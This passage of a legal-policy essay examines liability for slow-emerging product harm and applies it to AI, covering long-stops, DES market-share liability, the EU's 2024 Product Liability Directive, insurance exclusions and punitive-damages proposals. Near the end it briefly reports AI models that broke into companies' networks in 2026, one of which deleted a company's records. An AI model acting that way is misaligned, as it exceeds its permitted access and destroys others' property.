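Many American states responded to open-ended liability by adopting long-stops for products, often starting in the 1970s. A long-stop is a final deadline for suing that runs from the defendant's act or the product's sale, regardless of what the victim knew. It gives companies and their insurers a date after which they no longer need to plan for claims.

A time limit can end a claim before the injury exists. Under a 1985 Indiana law on workers' compensation, asbestos victims received nothing unless the disease disabled them within 20 years of their last exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, takes 30 to 35 years to appear, so the law barred most of these patients from compensation while they were still healthy.

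### Market shares and the drug DES

Even a victim who sues in time may not know whom to sue. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriage. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters, though not until at least 10 or 12 years after birth. Judith Sindell sued within a year of learning of the danger, but about 200 companies had made the drug and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother.

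In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let Sindell's case continue. The court began with a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so each hunter had to prove that it was not his. With 200 possible manufacturers, that rule would have been unfair to the five companies in Sindell's appeal. The court instead used each company's market share to measure the chance that it was responsible. If the plaintiff sued companies that together held a "substantial share" of the market, each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

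Suppose a daughter's losses are $1 million and she sues companies with 45, 20 and 10 per cent of the market. They pay $450,000, $200,000 and $100,000. She bears the other $250,000, because the court ruled in 1988 that no company owes more than its own share.

Justice Frank Richardson objected in his dissent that a company would have to pay even when it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. That was true of any single case, but the majority answered that over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This works only if courts can measure the market and plaintiffs sue companies that together hold enough of it. The Supreme Court of California had left "substantial" undefined, and in 1985 it held that suing one company with 10 per cent of the market was not enough. Most other states never adopted market-share liability.

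Market-share liability would be difficult to apply to AI. Every DES maker used the same formula, so each pill carried the same risk. But two chatbots may differ greatly in how they respond to a suicidal user, and a court could not tell from their market shares which was more dangerous.

### Paying for tests before anyone is ill

Sindell also asked for free clinics to test other women whose mothers had taken DES. Lawyers call this a claim for medical monitoring. Such claims let exposed people recover the cost of check-ups before they fall ill, and they avoid the problem of late discovery because people sue over the exposure itself.

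American courts disagree about whether people who have been exposed to a hazard but are not yet ill can recover the cost of medical monitoring. In 1987 New Jersey's highest court allowed about $8.2 million for the medical surveillance of more than 300 residents whose wells a landfill had contaminated. Ten years later the US Supreme Court refused to award a railway worker a lump sum for check-ups because he had worked in asbestos dust but was not ill. He had sued under the same federal law as Urie. The court feared that many claims from healthy people would leave less money for the sick.

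That fear is partly justified. If 100,000 people were exposed and one in 1,000 will fall ill, tests costing $300 a year for ten years come to $300 million, or $3 million for each illness. Monitoring is worth the money only if the risk is high enough and a test can find the disease while treatment still helps. Bone scans could do this for the patients in the invented thyroid program, but no comparable scan exists for someone slowly becoming dependent on a companion app.

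### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines a discovery rule with two long-stops. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

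The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that lawyers had disputed whether the old directive did. The new one excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. A company that makes a component, such as the model inside another firm's app, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

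The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". That would include severe depression but probably not loneliness without a diagnosis. The directive also covers damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer whose AI agent wastes her savings has no claim under it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Borrowers who overpaid because of a faulty lending program would likewise have to use other laws.

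| Rule | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Limitation period | Three years from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable |
| Ordinary long-stop | Ten years from when the product came onto the market |
| Long-stop for latent injury | 25 years, if the latency of the injury prevented a claim within ten |
| Undiscoverable defects | No liability if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect |

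The three-year rule favours claimants more than the rule applied to the American veteran, because the time limit starts only once the claimant has knowledge of the defect as well as the injury and its cause.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from an update within its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An ordinary update does not restart the long-stop, but a "substantial modification" does. Where no safety rule defines that term, it means an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that also creates or increases a danger.

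The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on whether science could have revealed the defect, so a company gains nothing by knowing less than everyone else. But a whole field can remain ignorant if manufacturers control most of the research, as they did with leaded petrol, or most of the data, as AI developers now do with chatbots. The natural reading is that a manufacturer that can still update its software must also take account of knowledge that emerges after the sale. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may also exclude it for particular kinds of product.

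EU countries have to write the directive into national law before people can rely on it against a company. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

### The thyroid program under the directive

Suppose the maker of the thyroid program placed it on the German market on 15 January 2030. The program sets doses slightly too high, the first additional fractures occur in 2036, and a study published on 1 March 2043 identifies the cause. Three patients who took the excess doses each break a hip: Anna in 2036, Jonas in 2041 and Clara in 2056.

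| Patient | Three-year limit | Long-stop | Can the patient sue on 1 June 2044? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 March 2046 | 15 January 2040, unless a court treats her injury as latent | Probably not |
| Jonas | 1 March 2046 | 15 January 2055 | Yes |
| Clara | Has not started | 15 January 2055 | No, and by 2056 it will be too late |

Anna's position is the strangest because she could lose her claim for having been injured sooner than Jonas. Her hip broke nearly four years before the ordinary long-stop, so she had time to sue, but she lacked the study that explained the injury. The 25-year limit applies only when "the latency of a personal injury" caused the delay, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes this as symptoms that are slow to emerge. Anna could argue that her real injury was the thinning of her bones, which she could not feel. If the court disagrees,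 her claim fails. The directive allows more time when an injury is slow to emerge, but not when its cause is slow to be identified, although in this example detection and attribution took longer than the injury took to develop.

A major change to the program would not help Anna. If the maker rebuilt it in 2038 in a way that counted as a substantial modification, a new ten-year period would start for the modified program, but the old version had already set the doses that led to her broken hip.

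Jonas still has to show that the program caused his fracture. If he proves that the program was defective, the court must presume that the defect caused his injury, as long as the injury is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". A broken hip is consistent with too much thyroid hormone. The maker may rebut the presumption, and its best evidence is the same study, which found that five in every six of these fractures would have happened anyway. The maker would pay for all 6,000 fractures a year if this rebuttal failed against every patient, and for none if it always succeeded, even though the program caused 1,000 of them. Under a rule like the one in Sindell, each patient would receive a sixth of their damages, but the directive contains no such rule.

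The maker's remaining defence would probably fail. Doctors already know that excess thyroid hormone weakens bones, so the maker could hardly prove that nobody could have discovered the fault.

### The gap left by a withdrawn law

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

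Van Sparrentak is right that the new directive leaves a gap. It covers only products that somebody has placed on the market or put into service, and it compensates only people, so it would be of little help to the companies that unreleased models hacked in 2026. Kokalari's answer does not fill the gap, because the AI Act's reporting duties and fines do not compensate victims.

### Why late liability deters weakly

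Liability also exists to make companies careful. In theory, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend up to that amount on preventing it. Harm that appears late weakens this incentive at several points, as the table shows for a product that will do $1 million of harm.

| What the company expects | Cost to the company today |
|---|---|
| It pays the full amount at once | $1,000,000 |
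| It pays in 20 years (discounted at 5 per cent) | $377,000 |
| Only one victim in four can sue in time | $94,000 |
| It also has an even chance of being insolvent by then | $47,000 |

The second figure is the sum that would grow to $1 million if the company invested it at 5 per cent a year for 20 years, or $1,000,000 ÷ 1.05²⁰. If only one victim in four can sue in time, damages must be four times the harm to restore the full incentive. With all three effects, damages would have to be about 21 times the harm.

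Discounting is the most debatable step. If the injury also lies 20 years ahead, a government might discount it too, and then the delay alone would not make the company careless. The incentive fails when the government and the company use different rates. At 2 per cent, $1 million of harm in 20 years is worth $673,000 today. A start-up that discounts at 10 per cent would value it at $149,000. Executives who expect to have left by then may discount it further.

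Insolvency limits what liability can achieve. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than two years after the first suit over a user's death. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in Noema that once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster is even larger.

### Insurers and their exclusions

Insurance could pay victims after a company fails, and higher premiums for dangerous products give their makers a reason to improve them now. But insurers are starting to exclude AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified insurers' positions on 461 combinations. Insurers advertised cover in 53 per cent of these, excluded the threat in 20 per cent and left the matter unclear in the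 rest. These figures are based on public statements, and the policies themselves may pay less.

Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, made standard exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues matched to 39 of the 55 threats. They found no product that would cover an insurer if one widely used model failed and harmed thousands of the insurer's customers at once.

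Exclusions are a particular problem when claims arrive late, because many professional and cyber policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A company that was insured when it sold a program in 2030 may find, when a claim arrives in 2044, that its current policy excludes AI. "Occurrence" policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy year, are safer for victims of slow harm. Insurers dislike them because claims can arrive many years later, which is also why companies dislike the discovery rule.

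*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on American nuclear accident insurance. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the next layer of losses. Such a scheme would suit a sudden disaster better than thousands of illnesses spread over 20 years.

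### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. His summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, first proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI. When a case reveals a larger, uninsurable risk, he would add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

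Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $20 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe through the same flaw. The risk of catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but the developer has little reason to take it into account because a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. To give the developer a reason, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

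That is 50 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil accepts that current law also requires malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that has not happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises four objections to the proposal: it would be constitutionally novel, smaller accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, and companies might hire better lawyers instead of making safer models. The objection about inconsistent estimates is the most damaging. If the jury in the example put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, the punitive award would be $10 billion, but at one in 100,000 it would be $100 million.

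Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run in return for cover against disasters. A regular survey of experts would set the price. The survey would reward answers that prove more common than respondents predicted, which is meant to encourage honesty when nobody can check the truth. Developers would pay while they were still solvent, a clear advantage over a lawsuit in 20 years. But the fee depends on estimates as uncertain as a jury's, and no survey method can correct a mistake that most experts share.

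Other critics accept Weil's aims but give lawsuits a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say.

Weil concedes that his approach would work badly if small accidents rarely preceded large ones, and that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Slow harm creates a similar difficulty, because for years there is no injured plaintiff to bring a case. A simpler multiplier would suit slow harm better. Weil notes that courts typically award punitive damages when a defendant has harmed many people who are unlikely to win their own lawsuits. That reasoning already supports fourfold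 damages when three out of four victims are too late to sue, provided the company's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering several proposals, none of which has become law. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has the most direct liability clause, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

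That clause would help a company whose network an AI agent had broken into. It might do less for a person who used a companion app for years, because she is a customer and the app did what its makers intended. A claim under a new federal law also normally expires four years after it arises, unless Congress sets another deadline. In 2019 the Supreme Court declined to add a discovery rule to a debt-collection law that did not mention one, so a bill meant to cover slow harm should include one.

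### Should an incident report count against the company that files it?

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it. A company that reports an incident, or raises its severity rating, may therefore be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The FDA's rules partly solve this problem for drug companies, because an adverse-event report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the reaction, and the company may later deny that it did. Courts also normally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs.

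The same reasoning applies to a revised incident report. If correcting a rating counted as an admission, a careful lawyer would advise against it. But completely shielding the report from use in court would deprive victims of evidence about what the company knew and when. A safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using a report as proof of fault but still let them use it to prove when the company learned of a danger. The EU directive tells courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions when they decide whether a product was defective, but it does not mention incident reports, so the question remains open.

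A report should start the limitation period only for people who learn enough from it to sue. A patient learns nothing from a confidential report to the EU's AI Office, but might learn something from a public one. If publication alone started the limitation period, however, a company could limit its liability with a vague notice that few victims would read. A letter to an identified person that names the injury, the product and the suspected cause is a much fairer starting point.

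Revised reports need separate treatment, because a first report can make an injury look too small to be worth a lawsuit. For example, Anthropic's first account of its models' 2026 break-ins did not mention that one of the models had deleted a company's records. The time limit for suing over the deletion should start no earlier than the corrected account in September, unless the company had already discovered the deletion.

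Long-stops are harder to adjust. If the maker of the thyroid program had revised an old incident report in 2041 to say that its doses were too high, Anna's ten years would already have ended. Legislators could pause the long-stop while a company holds undisclosed evidence of harm, much as many American states extend time limits when a defendant conceals a claim. The EU directive lets national law suspend the three-year period but has no such provision for the long-stops, so the EU would probably have to amend it. A pause would give companies a reason to publish corrections early, since the long-stop would stay paused until they did.
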